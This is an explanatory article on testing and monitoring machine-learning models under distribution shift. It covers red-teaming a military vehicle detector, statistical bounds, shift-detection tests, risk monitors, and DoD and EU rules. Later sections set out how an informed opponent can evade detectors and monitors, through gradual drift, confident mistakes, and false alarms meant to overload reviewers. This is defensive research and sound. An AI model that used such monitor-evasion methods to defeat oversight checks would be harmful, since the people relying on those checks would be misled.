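Testing a model on data from a new site, such as another hospital, uses real changes, so testers don't have to imagine them. But a single site may be unusually easy or hard. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the usual approach for relying on a single test domain and for not addressing pretrained weights, which come from earlier training on other data. If that data included photographs like those from the new site, the test is easier than it looks. The sites also weren't chosen to make a model fail, so testers can't infer much from the results about how it would perform against an opponent.

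Other tests apply artificial changes of increasing strength. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of change, such as fog and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Testers can see when performance starts to fall. For the vehicle detector, they could tilt the camera in steps of 10 degrees to see how steep an angle is safe. The National Academies compare this with stress-testing hardware, and want operators to know the limits it reveals.

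Artificial fog may not look like real fog. Developers can also train on a published list of changes, but in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* this training did not help with a newer set of similar changes.

Changes that do little harm separately can cause failure together, as the same benchmark showed, but testers can't try every combination. Twenty changes that are each either present or absent form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair with both changes present, with neither, and with each present without the other. However, a typical test then includes about half of the 20 changes, so a brittle model may fail all eight tests without engineers learning which changes caused the failures. The eight tests may also never combine three changes that are harmful only together.

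A red team plays the opponent and searches for failures. The National Academies propose two red-team scenarios for the Air Force. In the first, the opponent can use camouflage and concealment but can't break into any computers. In the second, the opponent also tries to break in. To test the vehicle detector under the first scenario, a red team might try different branches, nets and parking places, and keep whatever lowers the detector's confidence.

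A red team's results depend on its skill, time and access to the model, so testers need to report all three. Finding no failures in two days is much weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in six months. Even a long search can miss a serious weakness. KataGo's users missed one for years, although they weren't looking as systematically as a red team would. When the team finds a failure, testers can add it to the fixed tests and measure how often it occurs.

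### How many trials a test needs

The detector's failures with branches are easy to measure because they are common. With 300 photographs, a detection rate of 22% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 27%. Rare failures take many more trials to measure and may not appear in a test at all.

If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

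(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. They need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower that bound to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures apply to one condition. To get the 1% bound for each of 20 conditions, testers need 20 × 300 = 6,000 trials without a failure. A supplier who pooled those trials could claim a failure rate below 0.05%. That would be correct if the conditions were equally common, but the failure rate in any one of them could still be almost 1%.

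Each bound can also be wrong up to 5% of the time, and with 20 bounds the chance of at least one error is much higher. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, testers can allow each one a 0.25% chance of error. The 3 in the formula then becomes −ln(0.0025) ≈ 6, and the total rises to 12,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent. If 300 video frames come from ten flights and the frames from each flight succeed or fail together, the testers have only ten independent trials. Even if all ten succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%.

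### Why the bound doesn't cover an opponent

The bound applies to cases drawn at random from the same distribution as the test. Suppose the detector misses every vehicle with a blue tarpaulin on its roof, and one vehicle in 500 has one. A random sample of 300 vehicles contains no blue tarpaulins about 55% of the time. In that case, if the detector makes no other mistakes, the testers will correctly report a failure rate below 1%, since the actual rate is 0.2%.

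An opponent who learns about the weakness can put a blue tarpaulin on every vehicle, and the detector will miss them all. The testers' calculation was correct for a distribution that the opponent has replaced.

A larger random sample would probably have revealed this weakness, since 3,000 vehicles would almost certainly include at least one with a blue tarpaulin. If only one vehicle in a million had one, a sample of that size would almost certainly miss it, but the opponent could buy the tarpaulins just as easily. The rarer a weakness is in ordinary use, the more random trials it takes to find it, but rarity doesn't necessarily make it harder for an opponent to find and reproduce.

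Testers could instead sample from the changes they expect an opponent to make. The bound would then hold if the opponent had already chosen those changes, but not if the opponent studied the finished detector and chose different ones.

### Whether the ordinary test score predicts the others

All this testing takes a lot of work, so developers would like to predict a model's accuracy under changed conditions from its accuracy on the distribution its training data came from. Miller and colleagues found that they often can. They measured both accuracies for more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks.

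They plotted the results on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The models often lay close to a straight line when plotted this way. The R² values below give the share of the variation in accuracy under changed conditions that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Changed test | Models | R² |
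|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected photographs of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models without pretraining | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Performance can drop even when the line fits closely. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84% nominal accuracy scores 76% under the changed conditions, and one with 98% scores 92%, so the better model still ranks higher.

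The pattern did not hold in some tests. On Camelyon17, models that were all 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. When the researchers added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs.

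### How an opponent breaks the pattern

Miller and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why a straight line might appear. Two classes have their centres at μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions, with normal noise of standard deviation σ around each centre. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ. It also moves the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a line Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ and no constant term, the accuracies on the probit scale, z_P before the shift and z_Q after it, satisfy

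z_Q = (α/γ) × z_P + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ).

Here cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The cosine is then typically about 1/√d in size, so the last term nearly vanishes and a straight line remains.

When α/γ = 0.7, β/γσ = 2 and d = 10,000, a random shift typically changes z_Q by only about 0.02, so a classifier with 98% nominal accuracy still scores about 92%. An opponent who knows the weights can choose Δ to point in the opposite direction to them, making the cosine −1. This lowers z_Q from 1.4 to −0.6 and accuracy to 27%.

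This is the same √n advantage that the opponent had in the 10,000-pixel example. Miller and colleagues point out that the link between the two accuracies can become highly non-linear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, so a strong link under natural shifts doesn't make red-team testing unnecessary.

### Later doubts about the link

The link can reverse, so that models with higher nominal accuracy do worse after a shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies incorrect training labels as one possible cause. In its experiments with coloured digits, the link was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. With satellite images, stopping training before the models had fitted all the wrong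 labels kept the link positive.

A correlation that is positive overall can also be negative for a large group of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth, the correlation between nominal and changed accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for X-rays that made this correlation as low as possible. In a group of 55,000, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

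Both results can be true because the models with higher nominal accuracy can do much better on the remaining X-rays. Suppose model A has a nominal accuracy of 80% and model B 90%. On three quarters of the new cases, A scores 70% and B 68%. On the other quarter, A scores 60% and B 90%. Overall, B scores 73.5% and A 67.5%, although B does worse on most of the cases.

A search for a negative correlation could find one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selected cases on models the search had not used. They also found that randomly chosen cases gave a positive correlation, while the cases models most often got wrong gave a weak one. The selected groups are therefore not just difficult or mislabelled cases.

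These groups ranged from 6% of the test cases in a set of sketches to about three quarters in the X-rays. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The published correlations support a weaker claim. Models that were better on average tended to do worse on these groups, but the best model need not have been the worst, because the range includes groups with a correlation of about −0.3, where nominal accuracy explains only about 9% of the variation between models.

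A hospital can't easily use this search before buying a model, because the search requires correct answers for the new patients and hundreds of models to compare. But the hospital can test the model separately on known medical groups. Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest area, or with conditions affecting the lining of the lungs.

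The tests may also make accuracy on the original data look like a more reliable guide to accuracy under changed conditions than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the popular tests don't change shortcuts in a way that hurts the models relying on them. A cow classifier that uses the background would pass a test at a new farm if the cows there also stood on grass. Models that did better on the original data would then also do better at the new farm, but the developer wouldn't learn how they handle cows on beaches.

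Some developers estimate accuracy in new conditions without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how often pairs of models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that this worked almost perfectly without shortcuts in the data, but that models agreed more often than they were correct when the data contained shortcuts. This is probably because models that use the same shortcut make the same mistakes. The method could therefore make a model look safest when its shortcut has just failed.

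Nominal accuracy is still useful for choosing among models when the expected change resembles one where models with higher nominal accuracy also performed better under the changed conditions. It can't replace a test at a hospital whose patients or equipment differ in unknown ways.

### What official rules and guidance require

The National Academies found that most research on attacks uses benchmark datasets, which are inadequate for simulating attacks in military operations. They also found that defences designed for known attacks don't work against new ones, and that models often perform worse as they become more robust. They recommended that the Air Force fund research on this trade-off and simulate both known and new attacks.

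The committee was less worried about attacks that require unrestricted access to a model, which it thought unlikely to be practical against well-protected military systems. But it acknowledged that an attack developed on a more accessible model may work on the target, as happened in RAND's tests with edited image files.

For weapons, the main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires realistic testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must assess whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", as the National Academies quote it.

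The word "adaptive" implies an opponent who can respond to the weapon, and a fixed list of altered photographs doesn't test for that. Testers still have to judge what is "realistic and practicable". They could reasonably exclude a pattern the size of a football field, but they would struggle to justify excluding branches or tyres.

These requirements may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September 2026. An article in Just Security, written while the update was pending, argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete overhaul.

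The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Suppliers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against adversarial examples and other attacks.

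These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials. A supplier could therefore state an average accuracy of 92% in the instructions without mentioning a condition in which the system finds only 22% of its targets, unless another rule requires that figure or the buyer asks for it.

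## Detecting a shift after deployment

Tests before deployment cover only the conditions that testers thought of, so organisations also monitor running models for changes in the inputs and drops in performance. Changes in the inputs are easier to check because new inputs arrive all the time. Measuring performance requires correct answers, which often come late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Engineers therefore often track changes in the inputs instead, although these are only weakly related to losses in performance.

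### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares old inputs, drawn from a distribution P, with new ones, drawn from a distribution Q. It produces a number that tends to be small if P and Q are the same. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. If engineers raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, about 5% of tests will give a false alarm when P and Q are the same. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when P and Q differ.

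One widely used test measures the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2012. Suppose a function f gives each photograph a number, such as its brightness. Engineers can compare the average of f over the old photographs with its average over the new ones. The MMD is the largest such difference over a whole set of functions, as *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it:

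MMD(P, Q) = maximum over f of (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)]), with x drawn from P and y from Q.

Doubling f would double the difference, so the definition has to limit the size of f. It does this with a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. The allowed functions are those with a norm of at most 1 in the space of functions that the kernel generates. The squared MMD then depends only on similarities between pairs, and engineers can estimate it from n old inputs and m new ones:

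MMD² ≈ [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the pairs that match an input with itself. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 between two old photographs, 0.66 between two new ones and 0.62 between an old and a new one. The estimate is then 0.70 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the estimate would be close to 0.

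A permutation test checks whether the estimate of 0.12 could be due to chance. Engineers pool all the photographs, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the estimate. If they do this 1,000 times and get 0.12 or more ten times, the p-value is about 1%.

The classifier test instead trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

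1. Label the old inputs 0 and the new inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be by chance.

If nothing has changed, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones should be about 50% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each. The standard deviation of its accuracy on n test inputs would then be about 1/(2√n), or 3.5 percentage points for 200 inputs. An accuracy of 58% on those 200 inputs would be 2.3 standard deviations above chance, with a one-sided p-value of about 1%.

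If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power at a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. For a true accuracy of 58% and 200 test inputs, the power is 73%. Raising it to 80% takes about 240. Engineers who put more inputs into training may get a better classifier, but they have fewer left for the test.

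This test may show engineers what changed if they look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as new. But a small p-value doesn't mean that the change is large. With 20,000 test inputs, an accuracy of 51% would be 2.8 standard deviations above chance, although the classifier could hardly tell old inputs from new ones.

### How many inputs a detector needs

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared methods for detecting shift on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise, rotated and translated images, removed images of one class, and applied Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack. In many of the tests, they altered only a tenth or half of the images.

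The most successful method used the outputs of an image classifier like one a company might already run. For each of the ten classes, the researchers compared the probabilities the classifier gave to old and new images, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because they ran ten tests, they counted a result as a shift only if at least one p-value was below 0.5%, rather than 5%.

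The table shows how often four methods detected the simulated shifts.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Separate tests on each pixel value | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

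These averages depend on the mix of shifts that the researchers chose, and the images and networks are small by current standards. The ranking probably matters less today than the difficulty of detecting shifts that alter only a fraction of the images. With 100 new images, the best method detected 64% of shifts that altered every image but 25% of those that altered a tenth of them. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 66% of the shifts that altered a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that checking images one at a time might work better in such cases.

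The detectors also flagged harmless changes. They found a difference between the training and test digits in MNIST, a standard dataset whose split researchers usually treat as random. The sixes had slightly different shapes in the two sets. The difference was highly statistically significant, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but the study's check for harmful shifts classed it as harmless.

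### When a detected change does no harm

A study of tumour detection shows that the size of an input change can be a poor indicator of performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares an image of tissue with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. Without training the model further, they tested it on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from five hospitals.

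Three of the hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their 33,560 images served as the old data. The fourth and fifth hospitals used other scanners and supplied 34,904 and 85,054 images. Half of the images from each source showed tumours. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and compared each batch with the old data using three measures of distance (MMD, Wasserstein and Mahalanobis) and the classifier test.

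They divided each result by the typical result for batches from the old data, so a score of 1 means ordinary variation.

| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Classifier test | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in the tumour model's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

All four measures flagged both hospitals, but the model got much worse at only one. The Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better. A score of 2 for the classifier test is close to the maximum, because the test's AUC can rise only from about 0.5 to 1. An engineer who retrained the model whenever an input measure rose would have retrained it unnecessarily at the fifth hospital.

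The researchers then looked at the model's confidence. If pᵢ is the probability of a tumour that the model gives to image i, their index is

2 × (|p₁ − 0.5| + … + |pₙ − 0.5|) / n.

Predictions of 90% and 10% give an index of 0.8, and predictions of 53% and 47% give 0.06. The index fell by between 0.05 and 0.06 at the fourth hospital, where performance dropped, and rose by between 0.09 and 0.12 at the fifth. A second index, based on entropy, gave the same pattern.

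This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only two new hospitals and the 20 batches from each are not independent tests. At the fourth hospital, 20 batches of 5,000 add up to 100,000 images, almost three times as many as it supplied, so many images must have appeared in more than one batch.

A confidence index also can't detect confident mistakes. If every tumour prediction of 90% became 10% and every 10% became 90%, the model's answers would reverse but the index would stay the same. The Air Force targeting program, which gave mostly wrong answers with high confidence, might have passed this check.

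### Monitoring the error rate

If engineers have the correct answers for some of a model's inputs, they can measure its performance directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should ignore harmless shifts and that engineers should be able to check it continuously without getting more false alarms. An ordinary test fails the second requirement. If engineers run an independent test every day at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

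Let R₀ be the model's risk under the original conditions and Rₜ its risk at time t. The running risk is the average since monitoring began:

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t.

Engineers want an alarm when R̄ₜ exceeds R₀ by more than a tolerance they have chosen. They don't know either risk exactly, so they calculate an upper bound U₀ on the original risk and a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The alarm goes off when

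Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance.

Suppose a model made errors in 5% of 1,000 original cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(20)/2,000) ≈ 0.039, so the 95% upper bound U₀ is about 8.9%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm is triggered only when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds 10.9%.

Lₜ has to hold at every time step at once, so it is looser than an ordinary confidence bound, but it keeps the probability of ever getting a false alarm below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds however the conditions change, provided the checked cases are independent random samples of what the model is currently handling. It no longer applies if doctors check only the cases that look doubtful.

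The average itself also causes delay. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 15%, and engineers want an alarm when the running risk passes 8%. After s more days, the running risk is

(200 × 5 + 15s) / (200 + s),

which passes 8% only on day 86 after the jump, even if the engineers know every error rate exactly. If the jump had come on the first day, the running risk would have passed 8% at once. A monitor that averages over its whole history therefore reacts more slowly the longer the model has worked well, which helps an opponent who waits. Other methods track the current risk instead, but they can also react to brief problems that engineers might prefer to ignore.

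### A few true answers and many model-made ones

Checking cases by hand is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer checks. A second model supplies answers for the unchecked cases, and the method uses the checked cases to correct for that model's mistakes.

Suppose people check 100 cases and leave 1,500 unchecked. Judged by the second model's answers, the deployed model is wrong in 12% of the unchecked cases. On the 100 checked cases, the second model's answers imply an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 9%. The second model therefore seems to overstate the error rate by 2 points, and the corrected estimate is

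12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is bad, because its bias affects both groups equally and cancels out. But a bad second model doesn't make the estimate more precise, and relying on it can delay the alarm. The method therefore adjusts how much weight it gives the second model's answers, using only data from earlier time steps. This restriction lets it keep the same kind of limit on false alarms as the method that uses only true answers.

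In their main tests, the researchers used one checked case and 15 unchecked ones at each time step. They gradually added noise to an image classifier's CIFAR-10 photographs, and gave a small language model harder questions from step 200.

| Test | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of answers | Alarm with true answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
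| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

A method that used no true answers for the new photographs never raised an alarm during the first test. Adding answers from a second model shortened the delay by about 20% for the photographs and 12% for the questions. A better second model shortened it further. For the questions, the alarm came at about step 450 on average with answers from GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with answers from a small open-weight model.

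The improvement is modest, and the remaining delays are long. The researchers also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, which is a loose limit. A stricter one would make the delays longer.

### Estimating performance before the answers arrive

If engineers don't have the correct answers for recent cases, they can try to reproduce the current conditions on old cases whose answers they know. Leest and colleagues call this online model testing and show that it can fail if engineers misidentify the cause of a change.

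One example is a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. The records may show less listening because customers have lost interest, or because a database fault has replaced some listening counts with zero. In the first case, more customers will probably cancel. In the second, customers behave as before, but the model receives wrong information about them.

One existing method gives more weight to old customers who resemble current ones. It assumes that customers with the same records are as likely to cancel as before. Another matches the new records to old outcomes, assuming that the records changed and the outcomes didn't. The researchers tested both methods on the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

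| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Reweight old customers | Match records to old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half of the customers' listening counts to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was correct. When both changes happened together, assuming no change gave the best of the three estimates.

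Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two causes separately. They first copy the database fault onto the old records, for example by setting the same share of listening counts to zero. Then they reweight the old customers using only information that the fault didn't affect. If people under 30 were 20% of old customers and are 40% of current ones, each old record from that group counts 0.40/0.20 = 2 times, and each remaining record counts 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 times. Finally, they run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

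In tests with missing data on twelve public datasets, the combined method misjudged accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. Reweighting alone was off by 2.6 points, and assuming no change by 3.4. But assuming no change gave a smaller error than the combined method when estimating F1 on a loan dataset with missing data.

The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help. In one week of a simulated twelve-week trial, a fault hid the profiles of many customers, but fixing it would have helped little. A change in how the system recorded payment types did more damage, so fixing the most widespread fault would have been the wrong choice.

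In week 8 of the trial, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The cancellation rate had almost doubled since the previous week, and reweighting the customers didn't reproduce the effect. Correct answers took 37 days to arrive, so engineers who relied on the estimate could have gone more than a month without noticing.

All the database faults were simulated, and the main tests assumed that engineers had already identified them. The method also needs logs that show which data processing step changed. A company's logs may record a failed database update, but they won't show that someone has put branches on a vehicle.

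### How long an alarm takes

Even a simple rise in the error rate takes time to confirm. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, and engineers test for this once, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. By the normal approximation, they need

n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05))² ≈ 43.4,

or 44 cases with known answers. The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power.

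The approximation slightly understates the number of cases needed. With 44 cases, an alarm at five errors has a 6.8% false-alarm rate and 81% power, while an alarm at six errors has a 2.2% false-alarm rate and 66% power. By exact calculation, engineers need 52 cases to meet both targets. Smaller changes take far longer to confirm. By the same approximation, confirming a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) likewise finds that its continuous monitor takes longer, on average, to detect less harmful shifts.

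If the model handles 1,000 cases a day and staff check ten of them at random, they collect their 44th answer on the fifth day. By then the model has handled about 4,400 cases and made about 440 more errors than it would have without the change.

An opponent who needs only one success can get it long before monitoring detects the shift. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of working, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of ten attempts works. If staff check 1% of cases at random, there is about a 90% chance that they check none of the ten.

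Tests on the inputs are no better at finding a single attack. Suppose engineers compare 5,000 old photographs with 5,000 new ones, and the average similarity between photographs is 0.5. Chance alone typically produces an MMD of about √(2 × 0.5/5,000) ≈ 0.014 between the two samples. Replacing one photograph changes the MMD by at most √2/5,000 ≈ 0.0003, however strange the new photograph is, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

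### An opponent who knows the detector

Defenders can instead examine each input separately and reject those that look altered. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Adversarial examples don't need to have the properties that the detectors relied on to distinguish them from natural images.

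Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection can't be much easier than classification in one sense. Suppose a system accepts and correctly classifies every normal image, and if an opponent changes a normal image by a distance of up to ε, the system either still gives the right answer or rejects the image. Tramèr showed that anyone with such a system could, in principle, build a classifier that gives the right answer for every change of up to ε/2, without rejecting anything.

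In the proof, the classifier receives an image that an opponent has moved by at most ε/2 from a normal one. It searches all images within ε/2 of that image for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's answer for it. The search always succeeds, because the normal image is within that distance and the system accepts it. Any image that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the normal one, so the system's answer for it must be right.

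Nobody could use this classifier in practice, because the search would take far too long. Tramèr proposed it as a check on claims about detectors. He looked at 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, so those claims were probably overstated.

These results are from 2017 and 2021, so they don't show how well current detectors work. The proof still applies to any detector that meets its conditions, but it concerns changes within a fixed distance. It doesn't rule out a useful detector for a particular crude change, such as static on a recording.

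An informed opponent can also evade tests on batches of inputs. The best detectors in *Failing Loudly* first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and many different images give the same list. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that inputs can therefore change without affecting the compressed data. They didn't offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. An opponent who knows that staff check only low-confidence cases can look for confident mistakes, like those KataGo made before it lost its ring of stones. If engineers keep replacing the old data with recent data, an opponent may be able to introduce a change so gradually that no two neighbouring periods differ much.

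### What monitoring can still do

Monitoring works best against changes that are large or that an opponent repeats. An opponent who has to avoid setting off an alarm has fewer attacks to choose from and can use each one less often.

Engineers can detect a repeated attack sooner if they monitor each part of a system separately. If a company has 20 cameras and an opponent turns one so that its error rate rises from 5% to 50%, the error rate over all cameras rises only to 7.25%, and confirming this rise takes about 660 checked cases. Testing each camera separately takes only ten checked cases per camera, or 200 in total. An alarm triggered by at least four errors out of ten detects the turned camera 83% of the time and keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 cameras below 5%.

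An alarm about the inputs can also help staff decide which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the new images was enough for a good estimate of the model's accuracy. The model can be less accurate on the most unusual inputs than it is overall, so a poor result is a reason to check a random sample as well.

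Once staff know that performance has fallen, they can send more cases to people, return to an older model or switch to a simpler system. Leest and colleagues also mention warning everyone who uses the model's predictions. An alarm can come too late to stop a large payment, so a person may need to approve every decision of that kind.

The fallback needs testing too, since an opponent may want to trigger it. Someone who can make harmless but obvious changes to the inputs could set off an input alarm every day. If each alarm sends 1,000 cases to a team that can review 100, the opponent has stopped most of the work without causing any model errors. A company can reduce this risk by requiring evidence of lower performance before it switches the model off, but a real attack could then continue while the company collects that evidence.
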